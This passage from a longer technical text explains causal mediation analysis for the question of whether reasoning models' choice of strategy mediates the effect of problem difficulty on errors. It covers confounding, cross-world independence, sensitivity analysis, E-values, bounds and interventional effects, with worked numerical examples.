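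The recorded runs can't reliably estimate the natural direct effect. The estimate requires the error rate on medium problems when the model keeps to the requested language, but in Bengali it does so in only 1.6% of medium traces, compared with 97.9% of easy ones. To match the easy problems, each of those medium traces would need a weight of about 61 (97.9 divided by 1.6), so the estimate would depend on a few unusual runs.

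Letting the model choose which language to reason in on the easy problems would be more informative. If errors in Swahili then fell sharply, the language of the trace would be a likely cause. Shafique and Marchisio removed the instruction about which language to reason in for two models, but they used those runs to study the language of the final answer.

The change of language also occurs only in certain models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems at any difficulty level, so the language of the trace can't mediate the effect of difficulty for that model on those problems. On English problems, Phi-4-mini-reasoning reasoned in English on almost every attempt, but its error rate still rose from 6% at the lowest level to 86% at the highest.

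### Features of traces that end in errors

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem gives some evidence about the effect of strategy on error. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) made this comparison for six reasoning models on two sets of tasks: H-ARC, visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule behind a grid, and Cortes, questions about relations between things. The regressions held the problem, the model and the length of the trace constant.

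On H-ARC, traces with wrong answers contained 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters, but hedging had no clear link with errors on Cortes. The rate of repeated five-word phrases was 7.4 percentage points higher in traces with wrong answers on Cortes, while on H-ARC repetition was, if anything, slightly less common in them. Explicit self-corrections were not clearly more or less common in traces with wrong answers on either task.

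Each model attempted each problem only once, so the analysis compares models that solved a problem with models that failed it. It can't show how two runs of the same model differ. The errors were unevenly spread. On H-ARC, QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 puzzles wrong, while on Cortes each model made only five to eight errors.

Such results can depend heavily on the analysis, as with trace length. On H-ARC, failed traces were about 31% longer than successful ones on the same puzzle. On Cortes, Han-yu Wang found that successful traces were longer in a regression on the models' data alone. Failed model traces were longer when the regression also included human response times and assumed that each problem lengthened human and model attempts by the same proportion.

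The hedging on H-ARC and the expressions of doubt that Gjølbye and colleagues counted do not together establish that difficulty causes doubt and doubt causes errors. A run that has found no solution is likely both to contain more hedging and to end in a wrong answer, so hedging may accompany errors without causing them. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. An indirect effect requires both causal links to hold in the same model on the same problems, and a model whose hedging increases with difficulty may not be one in which hedging leads to errors.

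Han-yu Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times with randomly assigned token limits. This would remove the confounding between the limit and the error and show whether extra computation helps. It would not isolate the effect of strategy, because a model with a lower limit may also use a different method.

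## Why does the no-confounding assumption fail for trained models?

Estimating any indirect effect from recorded runs requires assuming that nothing outside the record influences both the strategy and the error. This assumption usually fails for trained language models because the same training affects both which strategy they use on a problem and how well they carry it out.

### Five conditions

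To calculate natural effects from recorded runs, researchers need five conditions to hold among runs with the same recorded covariates, such as topic:

1. Nothing influences both the difficulty and the error.
2. Nothing influences both the difficulty and the strategy.
3. Nothing except difficulty influences both the strategy and the error.
4. Difficulty doesn't change any variable that influences both the strategy and the error, even if researchers have recorded that variable.
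5. The strategy a run would use on the easy version carries no information about how it would fare on the hard version under either strategy. This is cross-world independence, or Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0) in symbols.

The first three make up sequential ignorability as defined earlier. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) use the same name for a stronger assumption. It requires a run's strategy at one difficulty level to be independent of its results at both levels, which includes cross-world independence. Researchers also can't satisfy it by adjusting for variables that the treatment has changed. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto prove that this assumption justifies the mediation formula if every strategy has some chance of occurring at each level.

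Many texts list only four conditions, and they differ on the last one. In *A First Course in Causal Inference* it is cross-world independence, while in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* it is the absence of confounders that the treatment changes. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that people often treat these two conditions as equivalent. They are equivalent only if the random influences on each variable are independent of those on the others. Otherwise, cross-world independence can fail even when the treatment changes no confounder.

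### What randomising difficulty secures

In an arithmetic experiment, researchers can write a problem template and randomly assign it short or long numbers. Nothing about the template or the run can then influence the difficulty, so the first two conditions hold. But researchers don't randomize the strategy the model uses, so the third condition may fail.

Imai and colleagues describe the same gap in an experiment on political attitudes. Researchers randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The mediator was how much the students valued public order, and the outcome was their tolerance of the Klan. Conservative students may value public order more and also be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever newscast they watch. Randomising the newscasts did not remove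 this link. Because no experiment can guarantee the later conditions, *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) calls it crucial to add a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far a violation would change the result.

Even the first two conditions fail if the difficulty score reflects something the model did during the run, such as hidden states it produced while answering. The strategy then comes before the supposed treatment and may be a confounder rather than a mediator. Ghassami (2026) proves in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* that no single formula applied to recorded data gives the right direct effect in both cases. If the strategy is a mediator, we average the effect of difficulty over the mix of strategies on easy problems. If it is a confounder, we average over the mix of strategies in all runs. In the running example, difficulty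 adds 15 points to the error rate when the model calculates and 45 when it uses shortcuts. With equal numbers of easy and hard runs, the first average is 21 points and the second is 27. The two averages would be equal if difficulty added the same number of points under either strategy.

### Familiar problems

A model trained on many problems like the current one is more likely both to begin the standard procedure and to get the answer right. Familiarity can therefore make a strategy look effective even when it has no effect.

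Suppose half of all problems are familiar to a model, at both difficulty levels, and its choice of strategy has no effect on errors. On hard problems, it behaves as follows:

| Hard problems | Runs that calculate systematically | Runs that take a shortcut | Error rate with either strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar | 20% | 80% | 70% |

Of 100 hard runs, 50 take a shortcut and 50 are systematic. The shortcut runs produce 1 error on 10 familiar problems and 28 errors on 40 unfamiliar ones, for an overall error rate of 58% (29 of 50). The systematic runs produce 4 errors on 40 familiar problems and 7 errors on 10 unfamiliar ones, for an overall error rate of 22% (11 of 50). Shortcuts appear to add 36 percentage points to the error rate.

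If the share of shortcuts rises from 20% on easy problems to 50% on hard ones, the mediation formula gives a total indirect effect of 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 points. The true effect is zero, because forcing the model to calculate on every hard problem would leave its error rate at 40%.

Researchers who recorded familiarity could compare strategies separately on familiar and unfamiliar problems, and the false effect would disappear. But developers rarely publish their training data, and it isn't obvious what makes two problems similar. A rough measure of familiarity can leave most of the false effect in place. If researchers misclassify a random 20% of the problems, shortcuts still appear to add 26.5 points within each group, and the formula gives an indirect effect of 7.9 points, nearly three quarters of the false effect without adjustment.

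The content of a problem can also affect both strategy and errors, even without similar training problems. A word problem full of irrelevant numbers may lead a model to guess, and may also lead it to use the wrong numbers when it calculates. Guessing may then look more harmful than it is. Models also tend to take shortcuts with numbers such as 4,000 and 7,000, which are easy to multiply by any method, so shortcuts may look safer than they are.

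### A formula for the bias

Okita (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators*, gives a formula for this kind of bias. Okita's question differs from ours. The cause is the model's mastery of a mathematical concept, the outcome is whether the answer is correct, and difficulty is the confounder rather than the treatment. If researchers regress correctness on mastery across problems, the coefficient they get is:

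β̂ = e + [Cov(m, D) / Var(m)] × ∂E[p]/∂D

Here e is the true effect of the concept, m is the model's mastery of it, D is the problem's difficulty and p is the probability of a correct answer. The second term is the bias. The model is less likely to use the concept on hard problems, so the covariance is negative. It is also less likely to answer them correctly, so the last factor is negative. Their product is positive, so the regression overstates how much the concept helps.

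In the example above, m is taking a shortcut, D is being unfamiliar and p is the probability of an error. On hard problems, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the variance is 0.25. Being unfamiliar adds 60 points to the error rate. The bias is therefore 0.15/0.25 × 60 = 36 points, which is the whole apparent effect of shortcuts.

Okita avoids the bias by using a prompt to tell the model to assume it has mastered a concept. The experimenter chooses the concept, so difficulty can't influence which prompt the model receives. On 67 problems from MATH, the highest-ranked concept for each problem raised the success rate by 21.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for an unrelated concept. Some of that gap could be luck, because the highest-ranked concept was the one with the largest of 3 to 15 estimates, each based on only ten samples.

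### Strategies that training selected

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program marks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Chen (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that models trained this way come to favour reasoning patterns with high success rates, while each pattern's success rate stays mostly the same. A finished model's choice of strategy therefore partly reflects how well each strategy worked on similar problems, which the third condition rules out.

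An experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman in *Select and Improve* (2026) shows how misleading the resulting records can be. They taught a small Qwen model an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10. In evaluation problems, the model applied a series of operations to a given number. In inversion problems, it had to find the number that the operations started from. The model could solve either type of problem by reasoning forward through the operations or backward from the end.

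A model that learned only forward reasoning solved about 100% of evaluation problems but only 60–65% of inversion problems. A model that learned only backward reasoning solved about 100% of inversion problems and 55–60% of evaluation problems. A third model learned both strategies and at first chose between them at random, solving about 80% of problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems taught it to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on both types.

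Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied how training affects accuracy, so their results don't include an estimate of how difficulty affects errors. They do show that strategy matters, since using the wrong one lowered the single-strategy models' accuracy by 35 to 45 points even on the shorter problems. Selection hides this effect in recorded runs of the third model after training. Forward and backward runs both succeed at least 95% of the time, so strategy would seem irrelevant to an analyst. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose its strategy at random, so a simple comparison within each type of problem would have revealed the effect.

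The frequency of a strategy can be misleading in a similar way. When 90% of the reinforcement learning problems were evaluation problems, the model used forward reasoning in about 90% of its attempts, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. Someone who saw only these totals might credit the improvement to forward reasoning in general, when the model had learned which problems suit forward reasoning.

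Training also improved how well the model carried out its strategies, since errors became rarer even among runs that used the right strategy for the problem. Chen found little such improvement. The difference may come from the training problems, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw gains in execution only when the reinforcement learning problems were harder than those used earlier in training. When training improves both strategy choice and execution on the same kinds of problem, the kind of problem becomes a confounder.

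### Partial knowledge of the answer

A model's activations may contain information about its answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe can predict the final answer from activations recorded before the trace begins. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer far more often than equally large pushes in perpendicular directions, so the model seems to use this information.

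Such early knowledge could easily also influence the strategy. A model that already has the right answer may write a short, orderly derivation, while one without an answer may try several approaches and then guess. Trying several approaches would then be correlated with errors even if it didn't cause them.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found an early state that affects both the trace and what follows it. They studied whether a model decided to call an external tool, not whether it made an error. A probe could predict the decision before the model started to reason, in some cases before the first token. Steering the activations against the decision made the written deliberation longer and reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

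The early state is a confounder only if it also affects the decision by a route that doesn't pass through the written reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that after a reversal the trace often justifies the new decision instead of resisting it. This suggests that the decision came first, but the altered reasoning may still have helped change it. Recording the activations isn't enough, because researchers would still have to know which parts of them to adjust for.

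### Confounders that difficulty changes

Some confounders depend on difficulty. A model is usually less confident on a harder problem, and low confidence may make it more likely both to guess and to be wrong. Familiarity also depends on difficulty if harder problems are rarer in the training data, as eight-digit multiplications probably are.

Trace length may also be a confounder, since harder problems often need longer traces and *To Think or Not to Think* links length to accuracy on some questions. But changing strategy also adds tokens, so length may both influence the strategy and result from it.

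Recording such a confounder isn't enough. Suppose researchers can measure confidence perfectly, and the model is confident on 80% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones. On easy problems, it takes shortcuts in 10% of confident runs and 60% of unconfident ones, or 20% overall. On hard problems, its error rates are as follows, and we assume that the strategy causes the differences within each row:

| Hard problems | Calculation | Shortcut |
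|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10% | 20% |
| Not confident | 30% | 90% |

To calculate the natural direct effect, we need the error rate on hard problems when the model uses its strategies from the easy versions. If the model lacks confidence on the hard version whenever it lacks confidence on the easy one, this rate is 29.5%, because the easy-version shortcuts are mostly applied to the problems where they do the most harm. If confidence on the two versions is unrelated, the rate is 27.0%. Separate samples of easy and hard problems can't distinguish these two cases, however large the samples are.

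Andrews and Didelez explain the general reason. The strategy on the easy version depends on the confidence the model would have on that version, and the result on the hard version depends on the confidence it would have there. The same factors influence both levels of confidence, so the strategy and the result are related across versions. Adjusting for confidence in a hard run doesn't reveal what it would have been in the easy run. If researchers leave confidence out of the analysis, the third condition fails instead. *Why Causal Mechanisms Are Harder Than You Think* explains that researchers can estimate controlled direct effects even with confounders of this kind, as long as they have recorded them.

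Researchers can give a model both versions of each problem and measure its confidence at the end of each prompt. They would then know how confidence on the two versions is related, and could choose between 27.0% and 29.5% in the example. This works only if they measure every such confounder.

### When cross-world independence fails alone

Andrews and Didelez also construct a case in which the treatment changes no confounder but cross-world independence still fails. The treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that slows walking only in people who haven't had the operation, and causes scarring only in people who have. Within either group, nothing confounds walking speed with quality of life. But because of the gene, how fast a patient would walk without surgery still predicts the quality of life they would have after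 it.

Something similar could happen in arithmetic. In the running example, the model takes shortcuts on 20% of easy problems. Suppose half of all problems contain many nines, and the model takes shortcuts on easy problems only when they have many nines, because numbers like 99 and 98 are easy to round. The nines cause no extra errors on easy problems. On hard problems, they don't affect the choice of strategy, but they create long carries, which raise the error rate under calculation from 10% to 30%. Shortcuts on hard problems fail 60% of the time with or without the nines.

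The averages are the same as before, so the mediation formula still gives an error rate of 28% for hard problems with easy-version strategies. But those strategies would replace calculation with shortcuts only on problems where calculation is already unreliable. The true rate is 0.5 × (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%) + 0.5 × 10% = 26%, so the total indirect effect is 18 points, not the 16 given by the formula. The bias is much smaller than in the familiarity example, but no comparison within one difficulty level would reveal it.

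To check for this in people, researchers would have to test the same person with and without the treatment, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. With a language model, they could test both versions of each problem and see whether problems that attract shortcuts on the easy version have different error rates on the hard version when the model uses the same strategy. A clean test would require setting the strategy on the hard version without changing anything else.

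### Strategies missing from the record

The formula also requires overlap (positivity). Suppose the model in the running example took a shortcut on every hard problem. The record would contain no systematic runs on hard problems, so it couldn't show how often calculation fails there.

Regression software would still produce an answer. Without an interaction term, the regression would apply the 10-point gain from shortcuts on easy problems to hard ones, giving an estimated total indirect effect of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If calculation would fail on 20% of hard problems, as in the original example, the true effect is 0.8 × 40 = 32 points.

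Adjusting for more variables can reduce overlap. After reinforcement learning, the two-strategy model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues used forward reasoning on nearly all evaluation problems and backward reasoning on nearly all inversion problems. Problem type therefore confounds a comparison of the strategies unless researchers hold it fixed, which leaves them almost no runs to compare. The better training has matched a model's strategies to problems, the less researchers can learn from its records about what the alternatives would have done.

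### Comparing runs of the same problem

Many of these confounders are properties of the problem or of the model's state at the end of the prompt. Researchers can hold them fixed by sampling many runs of the same problem and comparing those that used different strategies. These runs share the same content and familiarity, and they start from the same activations, including any information about the answer encoded there before the model starts writing.

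*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) takes this approach with 16 traces per question. For each trace feature, such as length, the researchers subtracted the question's average from each trace's value. They did the same for correctness and then correlated the two sets of differences. Questions that the model always answers correctly, or always incorrectly, contribute nothing to this correlation.

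*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much this comparison can change a result when predicting success early in a run. Bulut took 256 runs from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of 128 MATH problems and used a probe to predict, from the hidden states of the first four tokens, whether a run would end in a correct answer. The predictions were measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

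Across problems, the probe scored 0.849 (confidence interval 0.735 to 0.919). When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the average score was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). The probe distinguished problems by how often the model solved them but did not predict which runs of a given problem would succeed.

The explanation follows from how AUROC combines pairs of runs:

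AUROC (all pairs) = λ × AUROC (same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (different problems)

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs are on the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem gets 0.5 on those pairs. If each problem has only one run, λ is zero, so a very high AUROC may reflect only differences between problems. Bulut also scored each run by the success rate of the other runs on its problem, without using the run's own trace. That score reached 0.981 on the same data where the probe reached 0.849.

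Strategy labels can mislead in the same way, although Bulut's study doesn't use them and its treatment isn't difficulty. If a model takes more shortcuts on problems it usually fails, shortcuts will predict errors across problems even if they don't change the result of any single run.

Comparing runs within matched pairs of easy and hard problems also satisfies the cross-world independence assumption, if researchers sample the two versions independently. Within a pair, only the random choice of tokens varies, and the choices on the easy version carry no information about those on the hard version.

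Even when the problem is the same, tokens sampled early in a run can influence both the strategy and the error. Suppose the model copies a number wrongly in the first line of one run. The later steps don't fit together, so it abandons the calculation, estimates and gets the answer wrong. In another run on the same problem, it copies the number correctly, calculates and gets the answer right. The copying mistake explains both the estimate and the error in the first run.

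It is unclear how common this is. Bulut trained a second probe to detect differences between runs of the same problem. Its average AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32, then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. On this evidence, a run's opening tokens usually contain little information about its outcome. But a linear probe can miss information, and the study examined one small model on mathematics. Probes fitted to each problem separately could predict failure from the first tokens in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed runs were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning may well have caused those failures, but the recorded runs alone can't prove it.

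A model can also get into trouble later in a run. This may be why the spontaneous changes of strategy in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, which appeared in about 6.3% of traces, were associated with lower accuracy. When the researchers instead prompted models to reconsider answers they were uncertain about, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 8.4 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted models made a second attempt after finishing the first, rather than changing strategy midway.

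Token sampling partly solves the confounding problem because, given the same text so far, the sampler picks the next token at random with known probabilities. If two runs are identical until the token where one begins to calculate and the other to estimate, no earlier event can explain a difference in their results. Recorded runs rarely share such a long opening, so researchers usually have to create these comparisons by sampling many continuations from the same point.

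## What can still be concluded when there is hidden confounding?

In the running example, 16 of the 37 percentage points that difficulty adds to the error rate pass through the choice of strategy, if no hidden factor influences both the strategy and the error. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a factor would need to be to reduce the 16 points to zero. Readers can then judge whether a factor of that strength is plausible.

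### The correlation that would cancel the effect

Imai and colleagues start from the two linear regressions for strategy and errors, including the parts that the regressions don't explain:

M = i₁ + aX + e_M

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e_Y

Here e_M is the variation in strategy that difficulty doesn't explain, and e_Y is the variation in errors that difficulty and strategy together don't explain. The sensitivity parameter, ρ (rho), is the correlation between e_M and e_Y. It is zero if there is no hidden confounding, and positive if a confounder makes both shortcuts and errors more likely.

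Researchers can't estimate ρ, even when they randomise difficulty, because the recorded data fit every value between −1 and 1 equally well, and more runs wouldn't change that. Instead, they calculate the indirect effect for each value of ρ and report the value at which the effect reaches zero.

To find that value, we substitute the first equation into the second:

Y = (i₂ + b × i₁) + (c′ + ab)X + (b × e_M + e_Y)

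A regression of errors on difficulty alone therefore leaves b × e_M + e_Y unexplained. Let r be the correlation between this remainder and e_M, which researchers can calculate from the data. If the strategy has no effect on errors, b is zero and the remainder is just e_Y, so r equals ρ. The indirect effect is therefore zero when ρ = r. For any other value of ρ, the effect of strategy on errors is:

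b = (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

where s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of the remainder and of e_M.

These regressions have no interaction term, while our example has a strong interaction. But the total indirect effect depends only on what shortcuts do on hard problems, so we can apply the formula to the hard runs alone. The model takes shortcuts on 60% of them and gets 44% wrong, so the variances of shortcuts and errors are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464. A shortcut appears to add 40 points to the error rate, which gives r = 0.4 × √(0.24 / 0.2464) = 0.39. A hidden confounder that produced a correlation of 0.39 would cancel the total indirect effect.

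For yes-or-no variables, the linear formula is only approximate between the two ends of this range. Imai and colleagues point to a version that uses probit regressions. Kim combines the method with regressions that also estimate the shape of the unexplained variation, but these require a continuous mediator and outcome. When difficulty isn't randomised, a confounder can affect it too. In *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for the Baron–Kenny Approach to Mediation with Unmeasured Confounding*, Ding proposes a method for linear regressions that covers this case.

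### Is 0.39 a high threshold?

The correlation ρ between e_M and e_Y is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express it through the shares of unexplained variation that a confounder accounts for. If the confounder accounts for a share R²_M of the variation in e_M and a share R²_Y of the variation in e_Y, then ρ² = R²_M × R²_Y. Researchers can compare these shares with those of a recorded covariate.

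Suppose that, on hard problems, the topic accounts for 5% of the variation in strategy and 8% of the variation in errors that strategy leaves unexplained. A hidden confounder as strong as topic would produce ρ = √(0.05 × 0.08) = 0.06. The table shows what this and some stronger confounders would do to the estimate of 16 points:

| Hidden confounder | Share of variation in strategy | Share of variation in errors | ρ | Total indirect effect |
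|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 16.0 points |
| As strong as topic | 5% | 8% | 0.06 | 13.6 points |
| Three times as strong as topic | 15% | 24% | 0.19 | 8.8 points |
| As strong as familiarity in the previous section's example | 36% | 37.5% | 0.37 | 1.3 points |
| Misreading the question, as in the earlier example | 16% | 100% | 0.39 | 0 points |

A confounder would have to be about six times as strong as topic on both measures to cancel the effect. That threshold may be high only because topic is a weak benchmark. Familiarity could be far stronger than topic, and researchers can rarely record it.

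*Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity* uses recorded covariates more directly, leaving out each one in turn and treating the resulting change in the estimate as the likely bias from a similar hidden confounder. If leaving out topic raised our estimate from 16 to 18 points, a hidden confounder like topic would imply a true effect of about 14 points.

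The direction of the confounding matters as well as its strength. In the newscast experiment that Imai and colleagues analyse, the indirect effect on tolerance of the Klan was −0.51 on a seven-point scale, and it would reach zero only at ρ = −0.68. Conservatism, the confounder they worried about most, would probably make ρ positive, so the true effect would be even more negative than the estimate. Confounding is more of a problem with language models, because unfamiliar problems and low confidence both make ρ positive, and allowing for a positive ρ shrinks the estimated effect of shortcuts. Numbers that are easy to multiply push ρ in the negative direction.

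Even weak confounding would overturn some published results. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examines whether migration explains changes in the supply of doctors after Australian bushfires. Its estimated indirect effects cross zero at a ρ of about 0.10. A confounder would produce this ρ if it accounted for 10% of the unexplained variation in both migration and the supply of doctors.

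A high threshold may also depend on the assumption that the regressions are linear. Imai and colleagues repeated the newscast analysis with yes-or-no variables and without assuming linearity. They sorted students into types by how they would respond to each combination of newscast and attitude, then limited how much the share of any type could differ between students with high and low concern for public order. When the shares could differ by about 2 percentage points, the indirect effect could be zero. The two scales are hard to compare, but this analysis makes the result look much more fragile than a threshold of −0.68 does.

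The method also covers only confounders that exist before the treatment. It doesn't apply to a loss of confidence that the difficulty itself causes.

### The mediational E-value

An E-value expresses the same idea through risk ratios. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Mediational E-values*, adapted it to hidden confounding between a mediator and an outcome. The calculation starts from the indirect effect as a ratio. In our example, the error rate on hard problems is 44% with the usual strategies and 28% with the strategies from easy problems, so the ratio RR is 44/28 = 1.57. The E-value is:

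RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.57 + √(1.57 × 0.57) = 2.5

A hidden confounder could explain away the indirect effect if it were associated with both the strategy and the error by a risk ratio of about 2.5 each, beyond the recorded covariates. Weaker associations with both would not be enough, but a stronger link to errors could make up for a weaker link to strategy. Researchers can also calculate an E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* reports E-values of 1.92 for the estimate and 1.67 for that limit among older women workers in Germany.

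An E-value is easy to calculate and requires no linear regressions, but it is also easy to overinterpret. A threshold of 2.5 is not high for a language model. In the previous section's familiarity example, unfamiliar problems had seven times the error rate of familiar ones and four times the rate of shortcuts. The E-value also depends on how researchers code the outcome. If we analyse correct answers instead of errors in the same runs, the ratio becomes 72/56 = 1.29 and the E-value falls to 1.9.

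*Application of an analytical framework for multivariate mediation analysis of environmental data* reports both kinds of threshold for the same indirect effect. To reach the first, a confounder would need shares of explained variation whose product is 0.187, or about 43% each if they are equal. The second, the E-value, is 1.55. Protection against confounding seems strong from the first number and weak from the second, so it helps readers to see both.

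Neither number shows how likely such a confounder is. Both methods also concern a common cause of strategy and errors, but cross-world independence can fail without one.

### Bounds without cross-world independence

Suppose experiments have measured everything they can in the running example. On hard problems, the model fails 20% of the time when researchers force it to calculate and 60% when they force it to take a shortcut. On easy versions, it chooses a shortcut 20% of the time. We still don't know whether the runs that would choose a shortcut on the easy version are the ones that a shortcut would harm on the hard version.

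The missing error rate, E[Y(1, M(0))], is the sum of two probabilities:

P(Y(1, 0) = 1 and M(0) = 0) + P(Y(1, 1) = 1 and M(0) = 1)

The first is the probability that a run would calculate on the easy version and would fail by calculating on the hard one. The second is the same probability for shortcuts. In each case, we know how common the two events are separately, but not how often they occur together. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet showed that if two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both occur is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1 or zero, whichever is larger.

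For calculation, the two events have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, so they occur together in at most 20% of runs and at least 0.20 + 0.80 − 1 = 0%. For shortcuts, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, so the limits are again 0% and 20%. Adding the limits for calculation and shortcuts gives an error rate between 0% and 40%.

The natural direct effect is this rate minus the 7% error rate on easy problems, so it lies between −7 and 33 points. The total indirect effect is 44% minus this rate, so it lies between 4 and 44 points. When this rate is at its lowest, calculation fails only for runs that would have taken a shortcut on the easy version, and shortcuts fail only for runs that would have calculated on it. When this rate is at its highest, shortcuts fail for every run that would have taken one on the easy version, and calculation fails only for runs that would have calculated on it.

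The range is wide, but it excludes zero. If experiments confirm the four numbers, the change of strategy must cause at least 4 points of the increase in errors, whether or not cross-world independence holds. The same steps give a range of −7 to 13 points for the pure indirect effect, so it could have either sign.

The range is much wider if hidden confounding is also possible and researchers have randomised only the difficulty. On hard problems, 32% of runs calculate and succeed. At most 20% of runs would take a shortcut on the easy version, so at least 12% would calculate on both versions and succeed on the hard one. The missing error rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 88%.

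| What researchers assume | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding, and cross-world independence | 21 points | 16 points |
| No hidden confounding | −7 to 33 points | 4 to 44 points |
| Only that difficulty is random | −7 to 81 points | −44 to 44 points |

Imai and colleagues note that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, and researchers assume only that the treatment is random, the range of possible values for the indirect effect always includes zero. Researchers then cannot determine even the sign of the effect, however much data they record.

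In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) prove that, with a single mediator, the range allowing for hidden confounding is always at least as wide as the range that drops only cross-world independence. They also show that adding up Fréchet limits, as we did above, always gives a valid range but not always the narrowest possible one. When an earlier measured variable also affects the mediator and the outcome, neither range necessarily contains the other. Researchers can then use the overlap between the two ranges if there is no hidden confounding.

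Breum and colleagues illustrate the ranges with a trial in which infants at high risk of peanut allergy either ate or avoided peanuts. Among the 530 infants they analysed, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed an allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator was whether the ratio of two kinds of antibody was above average at age five. The estimated direct effect was 6.6 percentage points. Assuming only randomisation, the effect could be anywhere from −32.2 to 41.3 points. Assuming no hidden confounding but not cross-world independence, the range was much narrower and mostly positive, though it still included zero.

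These ranges don't account for sampling error. Breum and colleagues say a bootstrap can estimate it in large samples, but may perform poorly when the quantities inside a minimum or maximum are close together. Our example has this problem because it compares 0.20 + 0.80 − 1 with zero, and the two are equal. They point to an exact method for such cases.

Recording more covariates can narrow the range. In the previous section's example about nines, the model always calculates on easy problems without many nines, so we know how the strategies pair up for that half. Calculating the limits separately for each half and averaging them raises the lowest possible error rate from 0% to 5%. The total indirect effect then lies between 4 and 39 points.

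### Drawing the strategy at random

Another option is to estimate an effect that doesn't depend on the strategy each run would have used on the easy version. For interventional effects, researchers replace that strategy with one drawn at random from the mix the model uses on easy problems with the same covariates. The interventional indirect effect is:

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

where G(x) is a random draw from the strategies used at difficulty x. In our example, G(0) is calculation with probability 80% and a shortcut with probability 20%, whatever the run would have chosen. The error rate on hard problems is then 28%, and the interventional indirect effect is 16 points. Cross-world independence isn't needed, because the draw is random by design. An experimenter who could set the strategy cleanly could measure the effect directly.

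Interventional effects also help when difficulty changes a confounder of strategy and errors. In the previous section's confidence example, the error rate needed for the natural effects was 27.0% or 29.5%, depending on how confidence on the easy and hard versions was related. With strategies drawn at random, it is 27.0% in both cases. *The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity*, a study of racial disparities in dementia, uses interventional effects for a similar reason. A gene variant that is more common among its Black participants is associated with both inflammation, the mediator, and dementia. Interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, because drawing strategies at random also breaks the link between confidence and strategy on hard problems. To estimate these effects from recorded runs, researchers still need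 to have recorded every confounder of strategy and errors.

Chen and Lin report the statistician Caleb Miles's objection that an interventional indirect effect can exist even if nothing is mediated in any individual. Suppose that on half of all problems, difficulty makes the model switch from calculation to a shortcut, but both strategies give the right answer. On the other half, the model calculates at both difficulty levels, although a shortcut would fail on the hard version. No run fails because difficulty changed its strategy, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But the model takes shortcuts on none of the easy versions and half of the hard ones. Assigning shortcuts at random to half of the hard runs would make a quarter of all hard runs fail, so the interventional indirect effect is 25 percentage points.

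Defenders of interventional effects can reply that experiments can test the assumptions behind these effects, at least in principle, but can't test cross-world independence. Interventional and natural effects are also equal if, among runs with the same covariates and the same strategy on the easy version, a shortcut does the same average harm on easy and hard problems. But experiments can't test that condition either, and our example clearly violates it. Chen and Lin conclude that the natural indirect effect is the more fundamental measure of mediation.

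The choice depends on what researchers want to know. A developer who plans to change how often a model takes shortcuts can use the interventional effect to predict the error rate under the new mix, although it doesn't explain why any particular run failed. Researchers who want to explain the failures can make the draw separately for each matched pair of easy and hard problems. The effect would then be zero on every problem in the example with no mediation. If researchers sample the two versions independently, the interventional and natural effects are the same within each pair, so the objection no longer applies.

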